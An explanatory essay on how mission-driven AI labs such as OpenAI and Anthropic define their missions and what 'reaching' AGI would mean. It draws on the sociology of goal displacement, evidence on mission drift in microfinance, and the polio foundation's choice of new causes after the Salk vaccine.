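# What happens to mission-driven AI labs when their stated mission is reached

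## What do AI labs say they exist to do, and what would count as reaching it?

Several companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) say they exist for a purpose larger than selling it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, set up Safe Superintelligence, a smaller company, with two partners in 2024. Each company has a stated mission, meaning the purpose it publicly says it exists to serve, and each mission refers to AI much more powerful than anything the founders had when they wrote it. A hospital or a newspaper can pursue its mission indefinitely, but a lab whose mission refers to a future event may still be operating when that event happens. Its staff, its investors and the public will then need to know what the old promises still require.

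The milestone is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Researchers use the term loosely for a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, rather than only one task such as playing chess. There is no agreed definition. The most consequential one comes from the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is an economic test, which a system passes by doing jobs well, whether or not it thinks as people do.

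### Nonprofits, public benefit corporations and two kinds of charter

A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to its purpose, but it can own a business. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money for research, and kept the nonprofit in control of it. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the company after a restructuring in October 2025. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation controls the company despite its minority stake because it alone appoints the directors and can replace them at any time.

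The company itself, OpenAI Group, is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. Anthropic is also a PBC, but it has no nonprofit parent. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, lists three things the company must balance: its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a purpose fixed in its founding document, "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The duty to balance these leaves the directors to decide how much each should count.

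That founding document is the certificate of incorporation, which lawyers often call the corporate charter. It is filed with a state (Delaware, for both companies) and sets the corporation's legal purpose, whereas the OpenAI Charter is a policy statement on a website. OpenAI's first certificate, attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's registry of charities, does not mention AGI. In 2015 the nonprofit's specific purpose was to pay for AI technology to be researched, developed and distributed. The certificate irrevocably dedicates the nonprofit's property to its purposes and requires that, if the corporation dissolves, any remaining assets go to another charity or to a government for public use. It has no provision for what happens if the nonprofit achieves its purpose. A later version of the certificate adopted the AGI wording, which Not For Private Gain's *An Open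 Letter*, part of a campaign against the restructuring, quotes as the nonprofit's legal purpose.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), under which California did not oppose OpenAI's restructuring, refers to both kinds of charter. OpenAI agrees to publish the "OpenAI Charter" as the principles by which the company will carry out its mission. The nonprofit must also give the state 21 days' notice before it consents to any change in the mission "as set out in the PBC Delaware charter". This notice requirement does not cover the OpenAI Charter, which contains the more specific promises.

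### OpenAI's mission on its tax returns

American charities file a yearly return, Form 990, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which includes a brief description of their mission. The programmer Simon Willison points out that this description has some legal weight, because the IRS can use it to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption. In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) compared OpenAI's descriptions from 2016 to 2024, which have six different wordings across nine returns.

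| Returns for | What OpenAI said it aimed to do | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | "Advance digital intelligence" in the way likeliest to benefit humanity, with no need to earn a financial return; help the world build safe AI | First wording; it also promised to share plans openly |
| 2018–2019 | The same | The promise of openness went |
| 2020 | The same | "As a whole" went from "humanity as a whole" |
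| 2021 | "Build general-purpose artificial intelligence" that benefits humanity | OpenAI would now develop safe AI itself, where before it would help the world do so |
| 2022–2023 | Build general-purpose AI "that safely benefits humanity" | "Safely" came in |
| 2024 | "Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | Everything else went, including "safely" and the words on financial return |

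The last change, which removed "safely", drew the most attention. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed it and connects it with OpenAI's move toward profit in *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. News coverage then overstated the change. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that every earlier filing had contained "safely", when only two had. The earlier returns mentioned "safe" AI technology, but "safely" first appeared as a condition on the benefit in the return for 2022. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, signed in November 2025, still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity" in its description of the year's work. OpenAI had also already used the shorter sentence, without "safely", in its 2018 Charter.

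So the edit is poor evidence that OpenAI stopped caring about safety in 2024. OpenAI's own explanation, which Gioino quotes, is that its words and approach changed while the goal stayed the same. But the edit did remove a commitment that outsiders could hold OpenAI to. In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, the mission field included a commitment that its work would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and a year later it contained nothing similar. Ebrahim worries, also in Gioino's report, that boards will be hard to hold accountable for safety when neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's mentions it. The memorandum with California adds to that worry because the company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions, and they must now work out for themselves how safety fits into it.

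The other substantive change got less notice, but it matters more for what happens after AGI. The returns up to 2020 described an activity, advancing digital intelligence, which has no obvious end. Those from 2021 to 2023 described something to build, which can be finished. The 2024 return describes a result in the world, and an organization that has undertaken to ensure a result is still responsible for it after the thing it built works.

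### Which missions can be finished

Those differences of wording correspond to three kinds of mission, and the labs have picked different ones.

Safe Superintelligence describes itself on its website as a lab with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. The company could finish this mission by building that product, at least if people can agree on what counts as safe and as superintelligent. The mission doesn't cover what happens afterward, so the company could keep the product to itself or sell it to a single buyer and still have done what it set out to do.

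OpenAI's current mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, an outcome for others that has no clear point of completion. The mission doesn't specify how much benefit is enough. On a generous reading, OpenAI could claim success once AGI did everyone a little good, but on a strict reading, one person left worse off would be enough to deny it. Success could also be reversed, because people who gain from AGI in one decade could lose by it in the next.

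Anthropic's mission is closer to guiding a transition, but it also includes some specific outcomes, so the categories overlap. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists "safely guiding the world through a technological revolution" among the company's values. People can usually tell when a transition has ended only in hindsight. The legal purpose in Anthropic's certificate would continue even after that, because advanced AI will need maintenance for as long as anyone uses it. The outcomes appear on Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* page, which sets out five "pillars", each phrased as something already achieved. In the first, "the technical problems of AI safety are solved", and in the last, everyone shares in AI's benefits. In her foreword to the *Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, says that the yearly report will lay out how the company defines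 success, and concedes that in some areas it can succeed only by working with other organizations and governments.

### Four things "reached" can mean

People who say a lab has reached its mission may mean any of four things: the technology has passed the milestone, somebody has declared that it has, the promised benefit has arrived, or a rival has reached the milestone first. Each of these would count differently toward OpenAI's mission.

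Even the technical milestone is ambiguous. In the Charter's definition, "most economically valuable work" might mean most occupations, most tasks or most of the world's wage bill. A system might "outperform humans" by beating the average worker or only by beating the best, and the definition doesn't specify how much supervision a "highly autonomous" system may need. OpenAI has also used a different definition. *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", with no reference to work. A system could meet that definition years before it met the Charter's, or possibly the other way round. In December 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Ten years* that the company had an AI able to beat most of the smartest people at the hardest intellectual competitions. That is decent evidence that the AI is "smarter" than humans, but rather weak evidence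 about how well it would do paid work. In the same piece, Altman said only that OpenAI now had "a shot to succeed at our mission".

Building AGI, by any definition, would not complete OpenAI's mission, because the mission concerns who benefits. In *The OpenAI Mission* (2019), co-founders Brockman and Sutskever described the task as getting the benefits of AGI, mitigating its risks and making sure that the benefits reach everyone. They listed among the dangers "an out-of-control economy that grows without resulting in improvements to human lives". In that scenario, OpenAI would have built a working AGI and output would have soared, but the mission would have failed. Still, people have confused building AGI with making it beneficial since the month the Charter was published, when The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported that OpenAI's mission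 would now be to develop such systems.

A declaration of AGI is a different sort of event, because someone chooses when to make it. In its Charter, OpenAI named no person or body to decide whether AGI had arrived, and it set no test. The choice can be worth a great deal of money. Until April 2026, OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft changed Microsoft's rights once AGI was reached, which gave one company a reason to hurry a declaration and the other a reason to dispute it. But a declaration can only change rights and obligations. It doesn't by itself bring anyone the benefit that the mission promises, and OpenAI could truthfully declare AGI when most of humanity had gained nothing from it.

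OpenAI's leaders now say much the same about capability in general. In *Built for broad benefit*, a plan published in June, the company's chief executive and chief scientist call frontier capability "only part of the job" and say the bigger task is to turn it into tools that help people thrive (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They compare AI with electricity in rural America in the 1920s, which took time to spread and reached people unevenly. They say OpenAI will achieve its mission if AI becomes a foundation for wider prosperity, creativity and scientific progress. One of their three goals is to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI".

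Progress toward that goal could be counted, but the count would measure access rather than benefit. A translator who loses her living to AI and receives a personal AGI has access, but may well be worse off. There is no agreed measure of benefit. OpenAI's memorandum with California requires the company to publish a report at least once a year demonstrating progress toward its mission, but does not specify what counts as progress. Not For Private Gain (2026) listed eight topics for the first of these reports, all concerning governance, such as how the safety committee had used its powers. The campaign's choice to focus on governance was reasonable, since an outsider can check whether a committee met more easily than whether humanity is better off. Because the mission is vague, it continues to bind OpenAI after AGI arrives, but it also gives the company a lasting reason to keep growing, since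 there will always be more benefit to secure.

OpenAI could still fulfill its mission if a competitor builds AGI first. Its Charter says the company will "consider our mission fulfilled if our work aids others to achieve this outcome". OpenAI also promises, in the stop-and-assist commitment, to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first and to help it. The wording on fulfillment sets two conditions. The AGI must be safe and beneficial, which is what "this outcome" refers to, so a rival's AGI that enriched only the rival would not qualify. OpenAI's work must also have aided the rival. If another lab built AGI without OpenAI's help and everyone on Earth prospered, the mission would not strictly be fulfilled under the Charter's wording, even though the world would have what OpenAI was founded to bring about.

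## Why do organizations stop pursuing the goals they were founded for?

Many organizations abandon their missions without coming close to fulfilling them. Sociologists have studied how this happens since the early twentieth century, mostly in political parties, government offices and charities. They call the central process goal displacement, in which a means, such as an organization's rules, income or survival, replaces the original end. They disagree about who causes it. Some blame leaders who protect their own positions. Others describe conscientious officials doing what their superiors trained them to do, or managers making reasonable concessions to outsiders. The disagreement matters because a remedy for self-serving leadership may not change how conscientious officials behave.

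### Leaders who live off the organization

Robert Michels, a German sociologist, belonged to the German Social Democratic Party (SPD) from 1902 to 1907, when it was the largest and richest socialist party in the world. The SPD promised to make Germany democratic and claimed that it already ran itself democratically. In *Political Parties*, first published in German in 1911, Michels (1966) argued that a small group of officials ran the SPD, much as small groups ran its conservative rivals.

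He begins by arguing that ten thousand members can't meet regularly or settle every dispute themselves, so they appoint delegates, whom they control closely at first. The early leagues of Italian farm workers required a four-fifths majority to elect a chief. Before negotiating over wages, their representative needed written authorization signed by every member, and any member could inspect the accounts, partly so that he would learn enough bookkeeping to take over. Some English unions filled the post by rotation or by lot. These methods stop working once the job requires legal knowledge, public speaking and a grasp of finance. The German socialists opened a school in Berlin in 1906 to train officials. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 101 already worked for the labor movement or got a post in it straight after the course, and the other 40 went back to manual labor.

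Expertise makes officials hard to replace, and they know it. Michels collected cases of leaders who threatened to resign to get their way. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialist deputies in the Italian parliament actually resigned after a disagreement with party members over the general strike, and voters re-elected all but three of them. Money gave officials another reason to stay. In the SPD's early days, a local representative kept his ordinary trade and took little or no pay, but his successors were professionals who depended on a party salary. Tolbert and Hiatt's *On Organizations and Oligarchies* stresses this financial motive and quotes Michels's remark that losing office would be "a financial disaster" for such people. The paper describes the same problem in large companies, where managers who know the business from inside are supposed to act for shareholders who don't.

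So far this explains only oligarchy, or rule by a few, and a few people could rule a party while still pursuing its founding aim. To explain goal displacement, Michels added that officials who live off a party will avoid anything that might provoke the state into breaking it up, such as preparing a revolution. Drochon, in *Robert Michels, the iron law of oligarchy and dynamic democracy*, quotes the conclusion that the party "gradually becomes an end-in-itself". In a passage he added after 1914, Michels used this to explain why Europe's socialist parties had not opposed the First World War, even though their doctrines suggested they should. He argued that they depended on the national state for their existence. Michels didn't think the leaders were corrupt, and on Drochon's reading he believed most had the best intentions.

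Max Weber, Michels's mentor, read an advance copy and sent him objections in December 1910. Weber disputed Michels's claim that power is always conservative, arguing that the directors of industrial trusts and the Jacobins in France had used their power in revolutionary ways. Leaders can therefore be more radical than the people below them. It is also unclear what the SPD's goal really was, since Drochon cites research suggesting that ordinary members wanted the party to turn from revolution to better living conditions. If so, the leaders who dropped the revolution were representing their members fairly well, and Michels had mistaken the party's program for the members' wishes. His own experience may have misled him, because he knew the party best in Marburg, where the members were mostly craftsmen, many of them printers who tended to defer to university men like him.

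Michels called his conclusion the "iron law of oligarchy", but his claim that oligarchy is inevitable is the part that has held up worst. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) accepts that large parties tend to fall under the control of their professional staff, but denies that they must.

### Rules that outlast their reasons

In a 1940 essay, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), the American sociologist Robert Merton described a kind of displacement that requires no self-interest. An office needs its officials to behave reliably, so it teaches them to feel strongly about following the rules. To be safe, it instills more feeling than the work requires, as an engineer designs a bridge to carry more than the expected load. The officials' attachment then moves from the purpose of the rules to the rules themselves. Sooner or later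 a case comes up that the rules were not written for, and the officials apply them anyway, so the devotion that makes the office efficient in ordinary cases makes it fail in this one.

Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen, which required five years' continuous residence in the United States. American officials ruled that the Antarctic expedition had interrupted his residence, even though he had traveled on a ship flying the American flag, as a valued member of an American expedition, to a base on land that Americans had explored and occupied. The naturalization bureau would not assume that the base was American soil, because that might have intruded on a question of international law. The residence rule was presumably meant to ensure that new citizens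 had a real connection with the country, and joining an American expedition hardly weakened Balchen's.

According to Merton, several features of office life strengthen the attachment. Promotion by seniority and the prospect of a pension encourage caution. Colleagues who don't compete with one another band together against outsiders, including the elected politicians they are supposed to serve, and may send an unpopular new minister more documents than he can sign, let alone read. Officials also take pride in doing things the established way, so Merton thought that blaming their resistance to change on vested interests was too easy and partly wrong. The polar pilot's case shows that honest people can cause the problem, though one case can't show how common it is.

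Merton's account implies that rules can fail to protect a mission even when people follow them. Unlike Michels's officials, who neglect their commitments, Merton's keep theirs to the letter after this has stopped serving any purpose. New leaders or lower salaries would not help, since nobody is profiting. An AI lab whose staff carefully completed safety tests that no longer affected any decision would fit Merton's description.

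### The price of outside support

Michels and Merton looked for the cause inside the organization, while Philip Selznick, a student of Merton's at Columbia University, looked at its dealings with outside groups. He studied the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which Congress set up in 1933 to bring dams, electricity and better navigation to a poor region of the American South. The TVA's leaders promised to work through local institutions instead of imposing plans from Washington, and called this the "grass roots" approach.

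Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) describes what the TVA gave up to keep that promise. The agency handed much of its farm program to the state agricultural colleges and their advisory services, which had close ties to the better-off farmers and their main lobby. In return, it gained allies in a region where powerful local opponents could have threatened its electricity program. But these allies also gained influence over the agency's policies. They disliked its plan to buy wide strips of land around the reservoirs for public use, and the agency retreated from it. The TVA also took their side in disputes with other federal agencies, including one that worked with poorer farmers.

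Selznick defined cooptation as the absorption of outsiders into an organization's leadership or policymaking "as a means of averting threats to its stability or existence" (quoted in *Philip Selznick*, Betz's 1964 thesis on his theory). Michels had noticed something similar when the leaders of the SPD and the trade unions took charge of a rebellious youth movement. They gave it a central committee on which they outnumbered the young socialists two to one. This tamed the challengers, whereas the TVA's partners changed the agency's policies after it absorbed them.

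Nobody at the TVA had to decide to abandon public ownership of the shoreline. Each concession made sense on its own, since a blocked agency would have achieved nothing, and the electricity program may well have been worth what the agency gave up. In Betz's summary of the wider theory, leaders have to win consent from the people and groups they work through, who have their own purposes. *Missing in Action* (2015), a reassessment of Selznick's work, also identifies as one of his main concerns how interest groups deflect an organization's goals.

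Betz reports that many critics accuse Selznick of treating an organization as if it were a creature with its own character. *Power Plays*, a later history of the TVA, reexamines his study and puts more weight on conflict, including the political battles of the New Deal and what it calls "ruthless domination". On that view, the farm interests may have won their influence in a fight, rather than being offered it by an agency looking for stability. The farm program ended up in the same hands either way, but the two explanations would call for different safeguards.

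### Stated missions and operative goals

All three theories assume that an observer can tell what an organization is trying to do. Charles Perrow's *The Analysis of Goals in Complex Organizations* (1961) gave sociologists two terms for this. Official goals are those stated in an organization's founding document, annual reports and leaders' speeches, and they correspond to the "stated mission" of the previous section. Operative goals are those the organization actually pursues through its budgets, hiring and daily decisions.

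Official goals are usually vague, often deliberately. A hospital can promise good care to its community without saying how it will divide its money between teaching, research and patients who can't pay. Perrow argued that the power to make those choices tends to go to whichever group can solve the organization's most pressing problem. A hospital that mostly needs money and respectability will listen to its trustees, who can supply both. Doctors gain power as medicine becomes more technical, and administrators gain power when coordinating all the specialists becomes the main difficulty. The goals the hospital actually pursues change with each shift in power, while its official goal can stay the same.

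Some gap between an organization's official goals and its operative goals, the ones it pursues in practice, is unavoidable, because a vague official goal leaves the difficult choices open. This makes it harder to accuse an organization of betraying its mission. The gap starts to look like displacement when the operative goals no longer serve any reasonable reading of the official one. A hospital that chose research over charity care would still be pursuing medicine, but a hospital that turned away the sick to protect its credit rating would be much harder to defend.

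Vagueness also makes displacement more likely, according to *Goal Displacement and the Intangibility of Organizational Goals* by W. Keith Warner and A. Eugene Havens (1968). They argued that when organizations neglect their main goals in favor of building or maintaining themselves, intangible goals are the easiest to neglect. A group that exists to strengthen rural life has no task as clear as draining a swamp, and no test of success as simple as checking whether the ground is dry. Its staff still need something to work toward and report, so they turn to what they can count, such as members, meetings and money raised. Those mostly measure the organization's own size and health, and in time the staff may come to treat growth as the goal.

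The argument is theoretical, and a more tangible goal would not fully solve the problem. A school that judges its teachers only by exam results gives them a reason to neglect whatever the exam leaves out. Founders therefore have to choose between a broad purpose that people can lose sight of and a narrow target that people can meet without achieving what it was meant to achieve.

### Mission drift and the need for income

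Mission drift occurs when an organization's activities gradually move away from its stated mission, usually toward whatever brings in money. It overlaps with goal displacement, since income is one of the means that can become an end. It has its own literature because the people who first worried about it mostly studied charities and social enterprises (businesses with a social purpose).

The economist Burton Weisbrod treated a nonprofit as an organization that makes several products. One is the service it exists to provide, which often can't pay for itself. Others, such as the goods in a museum's shop, exist only to subsidize that service. Commerce does no harm while managers put the service first, but it gives them reasons to change their priorities. They hire people who are good at selling, and then design services around customers who can pay. In *The Pitfalls of Profits* (2004), Weisbrod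 urged nonprofits to get out of commercial ventures. Relying on grants and donations carries a similar risk, because a donor with strong views can also pull an organization away from its mission.

In *Anchors Aweigh* (2019), Matthew Grimes, Trenton Williams and Eric Zhao complained that researchers often used "mission drift" as a criticism without explaining how it happens. They found two conflicting views in management research. One is that an organization that acts inconsistently loses its reputation and its supporters' commitment. The other is that acting inconsistently is how an organization survives when its surroundings change. Their theory therefore distinguishes types of drift by their source, and treats outsiders' perception of drift as something an organization has to respond to. So a charity could seem to have drifted when it has only found a better method, or keep its good name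 for years after its work has changed because nobody outside has checked.

### Did microfinance lenders drift away from the poor?

Microfinance is an unusually good test of these ideas. Its lenders make very small loans to people whom ordinary banks turn away, many of them women. Most of these lenders set out to reduce poverty, but many later came under pressure to cover their costs and attract commercial investors. A $1,000 loan costs much less per dollar to manage than a $100 loan, so a lender seeking profit has an obvious reason to move toward better-off borrowers. Researchers can look for this shift in lenders' accounts.

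*Financial Performance and Outreach* (Robert Cull, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Jonathan Morduch, 2007) studied 124 lenders in 49 countries, using average loan size and the share of borrowers who were women to measure how far each lender reached the poor. Lenders to individuals were more profitable than lenders to groups, whose members vouch for one another, but they reached fewer poor people and fewer women. The larger individual lenders also tended to serve wealthier clients, which fits the idea of drift. This pattern was weaker among group lenders, and lenders that made small loans were not necessarily less profitable. The study mainly compares lenders with one another, so a large lender with wealthier clients may have had them from the beginning.

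Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance Mission Drift?*, used eleven years of data on lenders in many countries to study change over time. Their main measure was also average loan size, but they added whether lenders made individual or group loans, whether they served city or rural customers, and what share of customers were women. They found less drift than critics had feared. Average loan size had not risen across the industry, and lenders had not shifted toward individual loans or city customers. But when a lender's average profit rose, its average loan tended to rise too. Higher costs also went with larger loans, so a lender that became more efficient could earn more without leaving its poorer clients.

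The reassuring half of this result calls for caution. A rating agency had assessed all the lenders in the sample, so they were probably better run than most. An industry average can also stay flat while some lenders drift, if others are lending to poorer people than before.

The larger dispute is over whether a rising average loan size shows mission drift at all. In *On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions*, Beatriz Armendáriz and Ariane Szafarz (2011) pointed out two ways the average can rise without drift. Borrowers who repay a first loan often qualify for a larger one, so the average goes up even if the lender keeps the same poor clients. A lender may also take on richer customers to pay for its work with poor ones. If a lender with 1,000 loans of $100 adds 100 loans of $1,000, its average loan rises from $100 to about $182. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the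 lender was deserting the poor, even though all the original borrowers still have loans.

Loan size can also mislead in the other direction, since a shopkeeper with a comfortable income may want only a small loan. To compare countries, researchers usually divide loan size by national income per person, which helps account for differences in prices and wages but does not show who the borrowers are. Even a perfect measure of who gets the loans would not show whether the loans helped them. Researchers still can't agree on how to tell when a microfinance lender has strayed from its mission, even though that mission is more tangible than most charities'.

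### Is displacement inevitable?

The sociologist David Sills objected that Michels and his followers had treated a common outcome as inevitable. In his study of the American foundation that fought polio, the volunteers kept pursuing its original goal until there was a vaccine.

Tolbert and Hiatt review other exceptions. The best known is the International Typographical Union, a union of American printers that Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied in the decade after the Second World War. It had two lasting internal parties that competed for office, and its leaders regularly lost elections. Members elected them directly and could force a vote on an issue without their permission. Officials earned little more than working printers, so a defeated president could return to his trade without a large drop in pay. Printers also worked odd hours, which led them to socialize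 with each other and talk about union politics. Tolbert and Hiatt caution that nobody can tell from one union how much each of these features mattered. Still, researchers who studied worker-owned cooperatives found some of the same features, including small differences in pay. The cooperatives also rotated jobs, so that no one could monopolize the knowledge Michels thought made leaders indispensable.

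Most of these protections have drawbacks. The cooperatives that lasted made their important decisions by consensus, which is practical only in small groups. Many American protest groups of the 1960s and early 1970s tried to do without hierarchy, and some found that they could hardly act. Coleman described the general dilemma. If every member has a veto, nobody can turn the organization against its members, but it can act only when everyone agrees. Michels himself doubted that formal rules would hold, and wrote that when people pass laws to control their leaders, "it is the laws which gradually weaken". But he ended his book less gloomily than its reputation suggests. He thought that education would make members better at criticism, and that democratic movements would keep producing people who asked "why?" about every institution, whatever their leaders preferred.

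Losing the original goal is arguably sometimes the right outcome. Founders know less about a problem than people who have worked on it for twenty years. Conditions also change, as do the needs of the people an organization serves. If the SPD's members did prefer better wages to a revolution, they were surely entitled to choose them. Sociologists use the term "goal succession" for adopting a new goal when the original has been achieved or has become pointless. A skilled organization that does this may do more good than one that closes.

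Some scholars go further and, as Tolbert and Hiatt explain, regard an organization as a battlefield where factions compete, and its goals as whatever the winning faction wants at the time. On that view alone, no one could accuse an organization of drifting, because its founding goal was only what an earlier faction wanted. But a stated mission is also a promise, and because of it donors gave money, employees accepted lower pay, and governments granted tax exemptions. These groups have a claim on the organization even after the faction that made the promise has lost. They might accept a new goal, but they can reasonably expect to hear the reasons for it, preferably while they can still object.

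### Signs that tell the three apart

Displacement, drift and justified revision can look alike from outside, because in each case the organization has stopped doing what it once did. An observer could use the theories and the microfinance research to work out where to look for differences.

| What to examine | Goal displacement | Mission drift | Justified revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets and hiring | Administration, fundraising or compliance grows while work on the purpose stalls | Money and staff move toward whoever pays | Money and staff follow a newly announced goal |
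| The wording of the mission | Usually stays the same | Stays the same, or changes later to fit the new activities | Changes before the activities do, or together with them |
| The reasons leaders give | Procedure, or the need to keep the organization going | Often none, because many small decisions added up | New evidence, or a change in the problem itself |
| What leaders count as success | Size, survival or completed procedures | Revenue and number of customers | Results for the people the mission names |
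| Who gains | Leaders and staff, or nobody | Paying customers and funders | The intended beneficiaries, sometimes at the organization's expense |

The most informative evidence comes from occasions when the mission and the organization's interests conflicted. A leader who wants a larger budget can usually describe a change of mission as a response to new evidence, but a decision that reduced the organization's income, staff or influence is much harder to fake. If every revision of the mission makes the organization bigger and richer, that is grounds for suspicion but not proof, because some good revisions also bring in money.

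The order of events also helps distinguish a deliberate revision of the mission from drift. If managers moved into a profitable business and rewrote the mission to cover it three years later, the new wording probably describes a drift that had already happened. A revision is easier to trust if leaders announced it early, let people who had relied on the old mission respond, and said what evidence would make them change course again.

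## What have organizations done once their goal was achieved?

Few organizations finish what they set out to do, so researchers have rarely been able to study what happens afterward. The sociologist Peter Blau described the usual result in 1955, after studying two American government agencies. When officials there achieved an objective, or events made it irrelevant, they looked for a new one instead of clinging to their old routines, as Merton's account might lead one to expect. Blau called this the succession of goals. Banton and Sills quote his explanation in *Voluntary Associations*: "The attainment of organizational objectives generates a strain toward finding new objectives." An organization needs new objectives because a finished task no longer gives its members a reason to stay or justifies its existence.

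This explanation applies whether or not the new goal is a good one. Blau's phrase covers both officials who move to urgent work they are well placed to do and officials who make up work to keep their jobs. To judge a particular case, it helps to know who decided the old goal was finished, what resources the organization had left, and who chose the new goal.

### The polio foundation prepares to win

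President Franklin Roosevelt, who had polio, created the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in January 1938 to lead the fight against the disease. He put his friend and former law partner, Basil O'Connor, in charge. O'Connor ran it autocratically and built up 3,100 county chapters. Their volunteers raised tens of millions of dollars in small gifts, mostly through an annual campaign called the March of Dimes. The money paid for research, training for health workers and care for patients. Baghdady and Maddock (2008), in *Marching to a Different Mission*, describe how the foundation planned for its own success.

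In 1951 Jonas Salk, one of the scientists the foundation supported, began developing a vaccine. O'Connor compared himself to the head of General Motors hearing that his car would soon be "declared obsolete", and he asked Melvin Glasser to join the foundation and be "in charge of worrying" about its future. O'Connor, Glasser and the executive director, Raymond Barrows, had all worked at the American Red Cross. The Red Cross had come out of the world wars too large for disaster relief alone, and had taken up public health work and blood donation. The three men may have found it natural to carry on because they had seen another charity do so.

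Glasser started with opinion research in early 1954, more than a year before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Gallup surveyed 2,000 Americans and the foundation's own volunteers. Columbia University's Bureau of Applied Social Research interviewed 234 chapter leaders and 1,000 members of the public. The bureau is also the corporate author of the best-known book on the foundation, *The volunteers, means and ends in a national organization* (Sills, 1957).

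Sills found that most volunteers had joined because someone asked them to. Some had had polio or had seen it in their families, but others wanted to do something for their town or liked joining things. After joining, they came to value the way the foundation worked. It had local chapters run by ordinary middle-class people, and most volunteers thought of it as a "citizen army against disease". None of this depended on polio. Sills expected the foundation to continue after polio was defeated, because its volunteers had already made it "something other than a special purpose association".

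He was right, and in 1967 the foundation was still a successful health charity. But this was not a very independent test of his theory, because the foundation's leaders had commissioned Columbia's interviews to help them decide what to do, and they read the results as encouragement. O'Connor said that closing such an organization would be "a criminal disservice to the American people".

### Choosing a new disease

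On April 12, 1955, scientists announced that a nationwide trial had shown Salk's vaccine to be safe and effective. Reporters asked O'Connor what the foundation would do next. In an oral history from Columbia University Libraries (2006), the health campaigner Mary Lasker recalled that he called mental health the greatest single problem facing Americans and said the foundation was considering it. Lasker urged him to go ahead, and thought it a great shame that he chose arthritis and birth defects instead. She told the interviewer she didn't know what had changed his mind.

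Baghdady and Maddock describe how Glasser drew up 28 criteria for a new program. The program had to address a threat to people of every region and class, so that the foundation could keep collecting small gifts from millions of donors. He found 16 neglected health problems and narrowed them to old age, mental health, arthritis and birth defects. In November 1956, he met O'Connor, Barrows and the medical director, Thomas Rivers, in the Bahamas to choose among them.

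They objected that mental illness was poorly defined and that little of the foundation's existing research applied to it. They also thought that shame about psychiatric problems would put off donors and that volunteers would have nothing useful to do. O'Connor doubted that old age would interest the chapters. Arthritis and birth defects suited the organization better. Both left children disabled, as polio did, and patients needed similar rehabilitation. Rivers thought a virus might cause arthritis, which would give the foundation's virus research a new use.

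The foundation passed over what its president had called the country's greatest health problem, largely because the problem did not suit its fundraising and its volunteers. This fits Michels's argument, since the foundation was choosing its goal to suit the means it already had. There is still a decent case for the choice, because a charity that is good at virus research and at organizing parents will probably achieve more against a childhood disease than against one it knows nothing about. The leaders had also made an unusual effort to find out which problems other agencies were neglecting. They surveyed the volunteers, but four men made the decision.

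By January 1958, the foundation was describing its victory, in the words of a newspaper column reprinted in *Eleanor Roosevelt* (2011), "not as an ending, but as a beginning". In July, O'Connor announced the new program to the press. The foundation dropped "Infantile Paralysis" from its name and became the National Foundation, a "flexible force" that would take on new health problems as they arose. It would continue its work on polio, and its first new targets would be arthritis, birth defects, other viral diseases and disorders of the nervous system.

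### What the change cost

The public did not support the new causes as it had supported the fight against polio. Contributions peaked at more than $64 million in 1954 and began to fall sharply soon after the vaccine's success. They fell for ten years, and income did not return to its old level until the 1980s. People believed that polio was over and thought of arthritis as a normal part of aging. They also knew little about birth defects because families tended to keep affected children out of sight.

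Polio did not end in the United States when the vaccine was introduced in 1955. The country had recorded nearly 58,000 cases in 1952, and the annual number fell below 1,000 only around 1962, after health workers had spent years vaccinating people. But donors stopped giving to the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis after the vaccine was introduced, while the foundation was still paying hospitals to care for people who had caught polio earlier. By 1959, its chapters in half the states were insolvent and together owed hospitals about $7 million.

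The foundation continued its mission in a new form, but O'Connor dropped his pledge to keep paying for polio patients' care. In 1960, he ended the policy and ordered the chapters to send a quarter of their net campaign income to a new research fund at headquarters. Over several years, he paid off the old hospital debts with money from chapters that had a surplus. Many volunteers still found the decision to end patient aid wrenching, and more left than expected as headquarters merged chapters to save money.

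The foundation also had trouble giving up Salk's vaccine. It had funded Albert Sabin's oral vaccine too, but it opposed licensing Sabin's in the United States in 1961 because it supported Salk's. Sabin's soon replaced Salk's anyway. The foundation might have had a principled reason for its opposition, since Sabin's vaccine contains a weakened live virus that can occasionally regain its strength. But the foundation existed to defeat polio and had paid for both vaccines, so it should have been well placed to welcome whichever was better.

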